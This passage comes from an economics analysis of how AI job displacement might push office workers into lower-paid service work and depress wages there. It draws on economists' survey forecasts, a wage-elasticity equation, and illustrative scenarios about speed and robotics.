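These medians come from separate questions and may not fit together exactly, but they suggest that when office and industrial jobs disappear, most of the people who would have held them leave the labour force, and the number of service workers rises by only about 2 million. Service workers' share rises by almost five points mainly because the total number of workers shrinks. A forecaster who looked only at the shares would overestimate the cascade, which the economists expect to be small.

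Each participant also ranked ten of 43 occupation groups by how much they expected employment to change by 2030. The share of economists who expected an occupation to grow was unrelated to its exposure to AI. Assuming rapid progress also did not lower their expectations more for exposed occupations than for others. Economists may think exposure is a poor guide to job losses, or each occupation may have had too few answers for a pattern to show.

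The survey also covers pay, but in broad terms. Economists expect the median household's income in 2050 to reach $100,000 after inflation if AI progresses rapidly, compared with about $93,000 on their expected path. Median household income could rise that much even if the incomes of receptionists or cleaners fell.

Economists disagree much more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI will improve. In their forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for 40% of the variation, and disagreement about how quickly it will improve accounts for only 0.2%. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. So a forecast of the cascade would gain more from better estimates of how people move between occupations and how pay responds than from better estimates of when advanced AI will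 arrive.

### An illustrative scenario

The wage equation for a single rung can turn such estimates into a forecast. In this example with invented numbers, an economy has 60 million workers on an upper rung and 40 million on a lower one. AI displaces some upper-rung workers, and 40% of those displaced end up on the lower rung. Lower-rung pay changes by the growth in demand minus the growth in supply, divided by the sum of employers' elasticity of labor demand (η) and existing workers' elasticity of labor supply (ε).

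| | 5% of upper rung displaced | 20% displaced |
|---|---|---|
| People displaced | 3 million | 12 million |
| People who move to the lower rung | 1.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Rise in labour supply there | 3% | 12% |
| Pay if η + ε = 0.75 | −4% | −16% |
| Pay if η + ε = 2.5 | −1.2% | −4.8% |
| Pay if demand also grows by 3% | No change | −12% or −3.6% |

The equation is an approximation that is most accurate for small changes. With constant elasticities, the exact fall in the worst case is 14%, rather than the 16% the equation gives.

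Suppose 1.2 million displaced workers who used to earn $80,000 a year move into lower-rung jobs, where 40 million people already earn $35,000, and pay there falls by 4%, to $33,600. The newcomers lose $46,400 a year each, or about $56 billion altogether. The existing workers lose only $1,400 each, but their losses also total $56 billion. An exposure count would leave out this second loss. A forecast of total output would not show it either, because it is mainly a transfer to employers and their customers.

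#### Using evidence instead of invented numbers

Estimates already exist for most of the scenario's assumptions, though none of them was made for this purpose.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of upper rung displaced | 5% (the scenario's lower case) | 15%, if everyone in Goldman Sachs's forecast of 9% of all workers came from the upper rung |
| Share of the displaced who move to the lower rung | 7%, from past moves to a lower broad group of occupations | 35%, if twice as many re-employed people as in the past took lower-paid occupations |
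| Elasticity of demand, η | 0.5, the lowest value Acemoglu and colleagues consider plausible | 1.34, which Fan takes from earlier research |
| Elasticity of supply, ε | 0.07, Fan's short-run estimate | 1.10, Fan's estimate for moves between skills |

The scenario's 40% is the assumption furthest from past experience. Judging by past layoffs, about 18 of every 100 displaced managers and professionals end up in a lower-paid occupation, but only six or seven end up in a lower broad occupational group. The smaller number fits an economy with two levels better, because most of the other moves would be within the upper level.

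With 15% of the upper rung displaced and no growth in demand, the estimates give these results.

| Share of displaced who move down | Rise in supply | Pay if η + ε = 0.57 | Pay if η + ε = 2.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.6% | −2.8% | −0.6% |
| 18% | 4.1% | −7.1% | −1.7% |
| 35% | 7.9% | −13.8% | −3.2% |

The largest wage fall is more than 20 times the smallest, even though both are based on the same number of lost jobs. The elasticities account for about a fourfold difference, and the share of people who move down accounts for a fivefold one.

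The higher elasticities are probably too high for a whole rung. The 1.34 measures how easily firms replace workers in one occupation with workers in another, which is harder to do for 40 million people. The 1.10 depends on lower-rung workers being able to leave for other kinds of work, when much of that work is disappearing. For the first few years, the column for 0.57 is the better guide. Over 10 or 20 years, the other column is likely to be closer, as firms design more services around cheap labour and young people choose different careers.

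The calculation leaves out people who would have moved up and now cannot. This matters for AI because its effects so far have come more through reduced hiring than through layoffs. In the three-rung example of vacancy chains, 14 bottom-rung workers missed a move up for every 100 top-rung openings that never appeared. At that rate, 3 million missing openings would keep 420,000 people on the bottom rung and increase labor supply there by about 1%, without anyone losing a job. Graduates who never get a first office job would increase it further.

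The calculation also ignores differences within the lower rung. If half of the 1.2 million newcomers became receptionists and shop assistants, in occupations with 8 million workers, supply there would rise by 7.5%. With elasticities adding up to 0.75, pay in those occupations would fall by 10%, while pay for the remaining 32 million lower-rung workers would fall by 2.5%, so the average fall would still be 4%.

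#### Speed

*Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, reports economists' view that the pain of the transition depends on AI's speed and breadth. If change is slow, older workers can finish their careers and younger workers can choose different ones. If it is fast, said Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, "you can get really wacky things start happening."

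Suppose demand for lower-rung work grows by 1% a year and the 4.8 million people in the larger case arrive over 12 years. Supply and demand both grow by 12%, and pay doesn't change. If the same people arrive in three years, supply grows 9 percentage points more than demand. Pay then falls by 12% if the elasticities add up to 0.75, and by almost 16% with the short-run sum of 0.57.

If pay would otherwise have risen by 3% a year, a 12% loss spread over 12 years slows raises to about 2% a year. Spread over three years, the same loss would cancel the raises and require a small pay cut. Employers seldom cut pay, so some of the loss would probably become unemployment instead. A forecast should therefore give the number of people without work as well as the fall in pay.

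### When the lower rungs close too

The scenario so far assumes that lower-rung jobs survive, but robots and driverless vehicles could remove some of them. Suppose 2 million of the 40 million lower-rung workers are drivers who lose their jobs while 1.2 million office workers arrive. Demand falls by 5% and supply rises by 3%. Pay falls by 10.7% if the elasticities add up to 0.75, and by 3.2% if they add up to 2.5. If pay could not fall at all, 3.2 million people would be without work.

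The last row of the table of four occupations shows the extreme case. When AI reduces demand for analysts and accountants while robots reduce it for cleaners and drivers, nobody gains by changing occupation, and each group bears its whole loss. Only growth in output can then make up for the fall in pay. In the simulation by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, a technology that affects most occupations about equally causes no noticeable rise in unemployment, because they assume that everyone works shorter hours and the number of jobs stays the same. A forecast that makes this assumption rules out the extreme case in the table.

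Robots may be some years behind AI software. Kording and Marinescu note that the cost of using AI for a given task has been halving roughly every six months. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation, and the decline is slowing. If these trends continue, displaced office workers could at first move into physical work. But an office worker who retrained as a lorry driver might later be displaced again, as happens at the end of Citrini's scenario.

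Karger and colleagues collected forecasts that allow for such machines. In their moderate case, robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can by 2030. In the rapid case, robots can help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people do. These cases describe what the machines can do, and participants could assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay their use. In the rapid case, economists expected the share of blue-collar workers to fall from 13% to 8% by 2050, but the share of care and service workers to rise from 46% to 57%.

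The AI specialists expected service work's share to reach only about 50% by 2050 in the rapid case, and the public expected it to fall to 42%. In the wage equation, the groups disagree about d, the growth in demand on the lower rung. If the economists are right, many of the extra workers could find jobs at close to the old wage, but if the public is right, people from higher rungs would be moving into occupations that were already losing jobs.
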